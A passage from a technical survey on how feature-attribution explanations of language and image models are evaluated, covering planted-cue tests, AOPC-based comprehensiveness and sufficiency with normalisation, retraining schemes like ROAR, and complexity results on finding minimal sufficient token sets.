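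The best of six existing methods had a hit ratio of 20.4% on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 1,000 tokens of context and 5.6% with 10,000. The misplaced scores often fell on common words such as "the" and on sentence breaks. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives. It searches for the biases that make the model's answer most probable, with a penalty for raising too many of them, and uses those biases as scores. Its hit ratios were 45.3% with 1,000 tokens and 15.4% with 10,000.

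Zhang and colleagues are too harsh in calling the drop with length a collapse. Giving every token the same score would yield 7.2% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 10,000, because the relevant parts stay the same size while the distractors multiply. Relative to that baseline, the best existing method improved with length, from about three times to almost eight times. The hit ratio also adds up thousands of tiny scores that a user looking at the top ten tokens would never see. A low hit ratio is a fair criticism of treating the scores as exact shares of responsibility, but a less convincing criticism of the rankings.

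The test also assumes that the distractors don't influence the output. A correct answer shows that the model found the message, but not that it ignored everything else, and the test has no equivalent of the second model that Bastings and colleagues used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that their test mainly covers retrieval and should extend to reasoning and dialogue, where identifying irrelevant tokens in advance would be much harder.

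### Edited sentences and internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) use planted evidence to test attributions to a language model's internal features instead of to tokens. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed took 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, trained a simple classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from them, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution, so the scores don't show which words mattered.

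One test used 100 minimal pairs, sentences that differ by one edit. Some edits deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, and others added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. The features whose activation changed between the two sentences served as the reference. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen feature the edit changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen feature it didn't change, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

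GPT-2 did respond to the deletions. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. They conclude that attribution finds the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. This conclusion agrees with the watermark results of Zhou and colleagues.

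But the gap between 0.792 and 0.520 may have as much to do with the sentiment word's distance from the end of the sentence as with deletion. The features come from the last token of each sentence, and an added clause puts the sentiment word right next to that position, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. Inserting words at varying positions would help to separate the two effects. The reference is also looser than in the retrained models, because a feature can change without affecting the output. All of these results come from one layer of one small, old model.

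### From planted cues to natural evidence

Planted cues are usually simpler than the evidence in real data. A made-up token, for example, has no synonyms or other meanings, and it appears in unrelated contexts only if someone puts it there. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) similarly criticizes many image tests for avoiding realistic correlations between the object and the background.

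Such correlations also make it harder to say what the correct explanation is. Suppose a model has to predict $y$ from two inputs, $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $n$ is noise unrelated to $y$. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Here $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, because it carries no information about $y$ by itself, but the model can't cancel the noise without it. Lighting can play this role in a photo. A reference that marks only inputs associated with the label would count $x_2$ as irrelevant, and a faithful attribution would score lower for including it.

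*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats attribution to suppressors as a defect because a user may assume that a highlighted input is connected to the outcome. That worry is reasonable when someone is using a model to learn about a disease, but leaving out $x_2$ would be a mistake if they want to know what the model computes.

Failure on a planted test is therefore more informative than success. Attention weights that miss the only informative words in a beer review are unlikely to be reliable on a hospital record. But finding a made-up token in BERT is much easier than finding an unknown bias spread over several ordinary phrases. The LSTM results show that a method that finds the token in BERT may not even find it in another model. Bastings and colleagues caution that other shortcuts or larger models might give different results, and their figures come from a single training run.

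Before explaining the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known cue and checking that the chosen method finds it. This takes little compute for a small classifier. For a large language model, it means fine-tuning a copy on altered data, and the copy may no longer process text in the same way as the original.

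## How is an explanation scored when there is no reference?

A planted cue supplies a correct explanation, but only for models or inputs prepared in advance. For any other output, researchers usually remove tokens in the order the attribution ranks them and record how the model's output changes. If the ranking reflects what the model used, removing the top tokens should change the output much more than removing the bottom ones.

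One can score an explanation without a reference by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the model still suggests the same code. This test needs neither annotations nor correct labels, so it also works when the suggested code is wrong.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For an input $X$ with $d$ tokens and an order of removal $r$,

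$$\text{AOPC}(f, X, r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl[f(X) - f(X \text{ without } r_1,\dots,r_i)\bigr]$$

One more token disappears at each step, and AOPC is the average fall in the output over all the steps.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced with *ERASER*, are both versions of this average. Comprehensiveness removes the highest-ranked tokens first, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked tokens first. The output should change little while the supposedly important tokens remain, so a lower score is better. Many studies average over a few cut-offs instead of every step. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how pruning attention layers from a language model affects explanations, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

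Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, a separate paper from the medical-coding study, demonstrate a problem with these scores using two tiny models. Each takes four inputs that are either 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$
$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When all four inputs are 1, both models return 1.0. Since each model is a plain sum, its weights are the correct attribution. Removing the inputs one at a time in the order of those weights lowers the output by these amounts:

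| Model and order | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_1$, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_2$, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both attributions are perfect, but $f_2$ gets better scores because it depends mostly on one input. Comparing 0.75 with 0.90 would wrongly suggest that the explanation of $f_2$ is more faithful. Raw scores are still useful for comparing two attribution methods on the same model, as in the *ERASER* comparison of LIME with attention, but not for comparing explanations of different models.

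### Every model has its own limits

How a model combines its inputs also affects the scores. Edin and colleagues describe a third model that returns 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. A fourth model adds the same amounts, but only when both inputs in a pair are present. With all inputs present, even the worst ranking for the "both" model scores higher on comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best ranking for the "either" model (0.60).

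Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could achieve for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.)

In the two linear models, a minor mistake and a serious one can get the same raw score, and normalisation separates them. Suppose an attribution for $f_1$ makes the minor mistake of swapping the two largest weights, 0.3 and 0.4, while an attribution for $f_2$ makes the serious mistake of ranking the input with weight 0.1 above the one with weight 0.7. Both have a raw comprehensiveness of 0.725, but after normalisation the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.68.

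Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets. They calculated the limits exactly for very short texts by trying every ordering, and estimated them for longer texts with a beam search. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

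The table below gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts. A value of 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
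| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly changed the order of the models and kept the order of the methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The model rankings are short, with twelve models spread over five training sets, so a few swaps can change a coefficient a lot. For a single input, normalisation cannot change the order of the methods, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. Small changes appear in the averages because each input has its own limits.

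Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models. Their criticism of such comparisons also matters for pruning research. Pruning changes the model, so raw AOPC scores could change because their limits moved, even if the explanations were as faithful as before.

Some differences remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions shared by the methods, such as tokens contributing independently, but they did not test this.

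A correct attribution may also fall short of the limits. In the "either" model, the Shapley values are 0.35 for each input in the first pair and 0.15 for each in the second. Ranking the inputs by these values gives the best comprehensiveness, 0.60, but a sufficiency of 0.40, while another ranking achieves a better (lower) 0.325. That ranking puts one input from each pair at the top, because one from each is enough to keep the output at 1.0, but its comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.425. No ranking is best on both measures, even after normalisation.

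### Inputs unlike the training data

Mihaila's objection that deletion produces inputs unlike the training data applies to all of these scores. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much such inputs can lower an image classifier's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently kept most of the information, and the first classifier failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

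Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the case against removal tests needs a stronger argument. For a given trained model, replacing the features clearly causes the change in output, and a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on things nobody means to explain, such as the random initial weights.

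They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure the importance of "superb", a removal test replaces it with BERT's mask token, leaving only a mask as input. The classifier never learned what to return for a mask, so its output depends on its initial weights. It might return 0.9 for "favourable", which would make "superb" look unimportant, or 0.2, which would make it look decisive (both numbers are invented). The test accurately measures what this classifier does with a mask, but a user learns very little from that about how it treats words.

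The choice of replacement matters too. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were more familiar to the model. Using the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed positions both did well. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. That last result may reflect a weakness in the measure more than in the method, because a plausible substitute can contain real evidence for another label and so lower accuracy without making the text unfamiliar.

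Their main remedy is to add a copy of every training text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and improved accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on all five datasets in the main results, for example from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Hase and colleagues explain that when the inputs are strange, it is easier to get a high score by finding a set of tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

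Edin and colleagues count this study among the eleven that compare raw scores across models. The criticism applies less here, because Hase and colleagues conclude that training changes the metric, not that one model has more faithful explanations. A more practical drawback is that the remedy produces a new model, so it can't help someone who needs to check an existing one.

Unfamiliar inputs also make the scores easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a classifier a detector for altered texts, so that the classifier can respond to them differently. On the clinical-trial articles from *ERASER*, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of a random ordering from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation when the model's developer also controls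 how the model handles incomplete inputs.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose scoring attribution methods with a procedure they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, and train a new model from scratch on the altered images. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

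They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put the uninformative inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so this worst possible ranking looked reasonable. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone. On three large image datasets, the standard gradient methods they tested, including integrated gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the attributions for several noisy copies of an image did much better.

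However, the retrained model is not the one being explained, and redundant features can hide a good attribution. Suppose a coding model relies only on "Former smoker" in a note that also contains "quit smoking". An attribution that ranks "Former smoker" first is correct, but a model retrained without those words can learn to use "quit smoking" and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend removing features at several levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

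*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies another cause of the poor results. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores and keeps those with negative scores, which can contain a lot of information about the label. In film reviews, for example, "superb" counts towards the label when the review is favourable and against it when the review is unfavourable. ROAR therefore deletes "superb" from the favourable reviews and leaves it in the unfavourable ones. Because the attribution was right, a retrained model can then learn that "superb" indicates a bad review, which keeps its accuracy high.

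Ranking features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, avoids this. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the procedure by keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest, and retraining. Higher accuracy then means a better attribution. They also propose updating only the model's final classification layer, which leaves most of the original model intact. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, this runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

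On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, all three gradient methods scored worse than random under ROAR, while integrated gradients consistently ranked first under the new tests. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their tests, because theory predicts that integrated gradients should perform best. This reasoning is partly circular. Their tests also remove features by substituting the baseline value that integrated gradients uses, which may favor that method.

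The prediction then failed on a larger model. Cai and colleagues measured a model's accuracy with only its highest-ranked features kept, subtracted its accuracy with those features removed, and combined the differences over all removal levels. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on a convolutional network but 3.31 on an image transformer, where it was almost indistinguishable from random. This time they blame the method and suggest that opposing contributions may cancel out along its straight path from the baseline. They may well be right, but if agreement with theory validates the test and disagreement is blamed on the method, the experiments provide little independent evidence that the test works.

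ROAR and a related test also persistently favour blurry attributions, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). All of this evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so it is unclear how large these problems are for text.

### Correcting the outputs

Retraining is also impossible without access to the model's weights. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, instead correct the model's outputs for a systematic error called missingness bias. In their example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible.

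The correction is a linear transformation of the raw class scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the class the model predicted for the intact input. On medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model score better on sufficiency for brain scans.

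The improvement in sufficiency is less impressive than it sounds, because sufficiency measures how closely the output for a reduced input matches the original output, and the correction is designed to bring the two together. It could therefore improve the score of almost any ranking. The corrected model also has different score limits from the original, so the objection in *Normalized AOPC* to comparing raw scores applies here.

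The measure of bias also has a weakness. It compares how often the model predicts each class on intact and altered inputs and treats any difference as an error, but a sound model should predict "healthy" more often if the removed patches include the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues show that the skew persists when they keep the patches most likely to contain the tumour, which suggests that much of it is a real artefact. Their method still requires class scores for many altered inputs, which some commercial language models do not provide.

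### Removing the same amount of information

Another way to reduce the problem is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. The metrics Soft-NS and Soft-NC do this. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept under Soft-NS and an 80% chance of being removed under Soft-NC. Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both.

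*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that this makes the result depend on the average size of the scores. On film reviews with a Llama model, most established methods kept about 20 words on average, while random scores kept 80. The random scores beat every established method on Soft-NS, probably because they left the model four times as much text.

Their fix raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

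$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep an average of 25% of the tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 40%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

Random scores did well even with equal amounts of text. Huang and Chan compared them with seven established methods and their own method, Grad-ELLM, on Llama and Mistral models. Averaged over five datasets, random scores beat all seven established methods on both measures for Llama. For Mistral, they beat all seven on Soft-NC, and also beat Grad-ELLM by 0.548 to 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its attention more evenly over the text, so random removal does more damage.

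A simpler possibility is that the metric mostly measures something other than faithfulness. Huang and Chan themselves say that it gives more weight to whether scores behave like calibrated probabilities than to whether the ranking is right. Unfamiliar inputs are probably still a problem too, because the test replaces embeddings with zeros, one of the options that did poorly for Hase and colleagues. On BoolQ, many of Llama's Soft-NC scores are above 1, so blanking part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it.

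### Different tests of the same explanation

Better ways of removing tokens would not make all the tests agree, because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* contrasts comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which compares the change an attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(X) - f(X - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

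Here $I$ is a random alteration to the input, and lower infidelity is better. The correct weights for both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have zero infidelity, so this measure does not favour the model that relies on fewer inputs.

But it can reverse other comparisons. Suppose one attribution for $f_1$ doubles every weight, and another gives $x_2$ and $x_4$ scores of 0.36 and 0.34 instead of 0.3 and 0.4. The doubled weights are in the right order, so the first attribution scores higher on comprehensiveness, 0.75 to 0.725. The second predicts the effect of removing any set of inputs much more accurately, so it scores better on infidelity. Which one is more faithful depends on whether the user reads the scores as a ranking or as amounts.

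A test that requires scores to match the change in output when inputs are removed can also be impossible to pass. Suppose either of two inputs is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both changes the output by 1. Edin and colleagues point out that the two scores would each have to be zero and yet add up to 1. Another test checks only whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to have this property pass automatically, so their results don't show how they divided the total among the tokens.

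Without a reference, a removal test can show which of several attributions best predicts how one model responds to a particular kind of removal. This is enough to expose a heat map unrelated to the output, but it can't show that the model's reasons are good, because an attribution that correctly highlights a spurious cue such as "but" should also do well.

*Navigating Disagreement* argues that the explanation's purpose has to justify the remaining choices. Its example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. Since the notice has room for only a few reasons, it makes sense to test a short list instead of a complete ranking. But the format does not determine what to compare the applicant with. Replacing a low income with the average income could put different reasons at the top than replacing it with the lowest income that would have qualified.

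## Why is it hard to find the best subset of tokens?

A text of $d$ tokens has $2^d$ subsets, and the effect of removing several tokens together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Edin and colleagues therefore calculated the exact limits of AOPC, which they needed for normalisation, only for texts of up to 12 words.

### Four different problems

"Finding the most important tokens" can mean any of four problems, and they can have different answers even for one short sentence. Suppose a classifier reads "Superb cast, superb script, nice score", and only the three adjectives affect its output. These are its (invented) outputs when some of them are missing:

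| Adjectives kept | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|
| superb, superb, nice | 0.92 |
| superb, nice | 0.90 |
| superb, superb | 0.82 |
| superb | 0.79 |
| nice | 0.57 |
| none | 0.50 |

The best subset of a fixed size $k$ is the set of $k$ tokens whose removal lowers the output most. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, pose this problem for a language model that has produced a text $y$ from a prompt $x$:

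$$\max_{|S| = k}\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } S)$$

In the example, the best single token is "nice", because removing it lowers the score by 0.10, while removing either "superb" alone lowers it by only 0.02. Removing both "superb"s lowers the score by 0.35, so they are the best pair, and that pair does not contain the best single token.

The smallest subset that preserves the output is the one with the fewest tokens that are enough without the rest. If preserving the output means keeping its probability at 0.75 or higher, "superb" alone is enough and "nice" alone is not.

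The best ordering ranks all the tokens so that removing them in that order gives the highest AOPC. Removing the two "superb"s and then "nice", one at a time, lowers the output by a total of 0.02, then 0.35, then 0.42, which gives an average (the AOPC) of 0.263. Starting with "nice" gives only 0.217.

The Shapley value averages over all subsets, so computing it doesn't involve a search. It is 0.163 for each "superb" and 0.093 for "nice". So "nice", the word that matters most when removed alone, comes last in the best ordering and has the lowest Shapley value.

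The number of candidates depends on the problem:

| Tokens | Subsets of 5 | All subsets | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 792 | 4,096 | 479,001,600 |
| 52 | 2,598,960 | $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{67}$ |
| 132 | 309,319,296 | $5.4 \times 10^{39}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{224}$ |

The lengths 52 and 132 are the median word counts of the longer Yelp and IMDB reviews that Edin and colleagues used. At 1,000 model runs per second, trying every set of 5 words out of 52 would take 43 minutes. Trying every set of 10 would take six months, and trying subsets of every size would take about 140,000 years.

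### When scoring tokens one at a time works

None of this would matter if the model were additive, meaning that each token contributes a fixed amount $w_i$ whatever else is present:

$$f(X_S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Removing token $i$ then always lowers the output by $w_i$, so we can find all the weights with $d + 1$ model runs, one on the full text and one with each token removed in turn. The weights solve all four problems. The $k$ tokens with the largest weights are the best subset of size $k$, and sorting the tokens by weight gives the best ordering. Adding tokens from the largest weight down until the output is high enough gives the smallest sufficient subset, and the Shapley values are equal to the weights.

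Language models are not additive. Related words can replace each other, as either "superb" does above. For the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", Chang and colleagues therefore expect a method that removes one token at a time to rank "his" above both "doctor" and "patient".

Scoring pairs of tokens as well would catch this case, and 52 tokens have only 1,326 pairs. But pairs would not be enough for "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", an example from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). Removing any two of the adjectives leaves the third, which still makes the sentence positive. Each extra synonym requires scoring larger groups, and a method that scores groups of every size has to check all subsets.

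### The best ordering needs fewer runs than it seems

The number of orderings of $d$ tokens, $d!$, grows much faster than the number of subsets, $2^d$. About $2^d$ model runs are enough for an exact solution, although Edin and colleagues describe their exact method as a search through all $d!$ orderings, and Zhou and Shah also give this search as the exhaustive solution. The $2^d$ figure is derived here from the definition of AOPC, not taken from either paper.

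Each fall in the output that AOPC averages depends on which tokens are gone, but not on the order in which they went. Let $g(R)$ be the fall when the tokens in $R$ are missing, and let $V(R)$ be the highest total that the falls can reach by the time exactly those tokens are gone. Then

$$V(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad V(R) = g(R) + \max_{j \in R} V(R \setminus \{j\})$$

The final step adds $g(R)$ whichever token $j$ goes last, so the earlier tokens should go in their own best order. Computing $V$ from small sets up to the full set $D$, a method called dynamic programming, gives the highest AOPC, $V(D)/d$. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest.

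For the three adjectives, removing one "superb" gives a total of 0.02, and removing both gives 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. Removing "nice" and one "superb" gives at most 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23. The best total for all three is therefore 0.42 + 0.37 = 0.79, and dividing by three gives the 0.263 found above.

With 12 tokens, this takes 4,096 model runs and 24,576 quick look-ups. A program that went through every ordering would also need only 4,096 runs if it stored each output, but it would still have to add up 479,001,600 sequences. The stored outputs can also be used to solve the other three problems, as long as "missing" means the same thing in each.

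The argument applies to any score that is a sum over the sets of top-ranked parts. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks image regions by a score of this form and approximates the best ranking with a greedy search.

Running the model once per subset instead of once per ordering makes some exact calculations practical. A 19-word sentence has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ orderings but only 524,288 subsets, which would take under nine minutes at 1,000 runs per second. Zhou and Shah rule out exhaustive search for film-review sentences that average 19 words, but at that length only the search over orderings is impractical. The number of subsets still doubles with every extra token, so 30 tokens would take 12 days, and 52 tokens would again take about 140,000 years.

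### What researchers have proved

Someone who can run the model but can't see inside it may have to test every subset. Suppose a model's output changes only when five particular tokens, and no others, are missing. Each run tests one set, so finding those five among 52 tokens takes more than 2.5 million runs in the worst case.

The formal results are stronger because they apply even when an algorithm can inspect the model's weights. They use standard classes of problems. An algorithm can solve a polynomial-time problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists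 believe that no such algorithm exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. They define a sufficient reason as a set of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. Their results cover three kinds of model:

| Model | Can changing at most $k$ features change the output? | Is a given set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? |
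|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

A ReLU network is a standard neural network whose units replace negative values with zero. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a counterexample, rather than a solution, is quick to check. $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in a single step.

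The problem is easy for a linear classifier, as it is for the additive model, because the $k$ features with the most weight are always the best ones to keep. For a decision tree, checking a set is quick, but choosing among the sets is hard. For a ReLU network, even checking a set is hard, because the check has to account for every combination of the other features' values. If 5 of 52 binary features are fixed, the other 47 have about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ combinations.

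Text explanations usually require less than this. They replace the missing tokens with one fixed baseline, such as a mask token, so checking a set takes a single model run. Even then, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. For any $\epsilon > 0$, it is also NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of features. Highlighting the entire text already achieves a factor of $n$, unless the smallest set is empty.

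Another way to relax the problem is to require only that the output usually stays the same. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study this version for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT operations. They ask whether fixing at most $k$ inputs and setting the rest at random can preserve the output with probability at least $\delta$. For $1/2 \le \delta < 1$, this problem is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, which researchers believe is much harder than NP. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from calculating the probability for each set.

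Estimating the probability is the less serious obstacle. If it is enough to tell sets that reach $\delta$ from sets that fall short by more than $\gamma$, then $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random samples, rounded up, give the right answer at least two times in three. For $\gamma = 0.1$ that is 220 samples, however long the input. Choosing the set remains hard even with this tolerance. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

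### Settling for a set with nothing to spare

A user might accept a set of tokens that is not the smallest possible but is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would also be enough. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) shows that accepting such a set lowers the complexity of the probabilistic problem to NP for decision trees and some other classifiers. A program can then solve it with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver.

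The obvious procedure is to delete tokens one at a time and stop when every further deletion would spoil the output. This can fail, because adding a token to a set sometimes lowers the output. Take the review "Superb, not bad", with a required probability of 0.75 and these invented outputs:

| Words kept | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|
| superb, not, bad | 0.92 |
| not, bad | 0.72 |
| superb, not | 0.70 |
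| superb, bad | 0.45 |
| superb | 0.90 |

Every single deletion takes the output below 0.75, so the procedure stops with all three words. Yet "superb" alone is enough.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that finding a subset-minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even when the replacement values come from a fixed dataset. But if the explanation only has to hold on average over the whole dataset, adding a feature can never lower that average, so deletion always ends with a subset-minimal set, and does so in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. Such explanations are useful for a table of patient data, where a column means the same thing in every row, but much less useful for text, where the seventh token is a different word in every document.

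### Averages are easier to estimate than to compute

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, but for different models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing them takes polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees when missing features take fixed baseline values. The same calculation is coNP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks, which read a sequence step by step. It is NP-hard for tree ensembles that vote on a class, but takes polynomial time for those that add up their trees' outputs, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

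*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that when features vary independently, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, which makes Shapley values intractable for logistic regression. So the smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a linear classifier and hard to find for a decision tree, but the reverse can be true of Shapley values. A proof that one kind of explanation is hard to compute therefore doesn't show that another kind is.

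In practice, the Shapley value is much easier to approximate than the search problems, because it is an average and a random sample can estimate an average. If the output lies between 0 and 1, averaging over 1,000 random orderings gives each token's value with a standard error of at most 0.032. For 132 tokens, this takes about 130,000 model runs instead of $5.4 \times 10^{39}$. But 1,000 random sets of 5 tokens from a 52-token text have only a 0.04% chance of including the best set.

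### One text and one trained model

The hardness theorems describe how the work grows over all models of a given kind and all input lengths, so they don't show that any particular text is hard. Trying every subset of a 12-token review, for example, takes only 4,096 runs. The proofs also rely on networks built to encode logic puzzles or graph problems, and there is no obvious reason training would produce such networks. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues likewise note that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics.

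The number of tokens the model needs is probably one such property. A 52-token text has 23,478 subsets of one, two or three tokens, which take 23 seconds to check at 1,000 runs per second. If some set of three preserves the output and no smaller set does, then three is the minimum for that baseline. An exact search can therefore find explanations that rest on only a few words.

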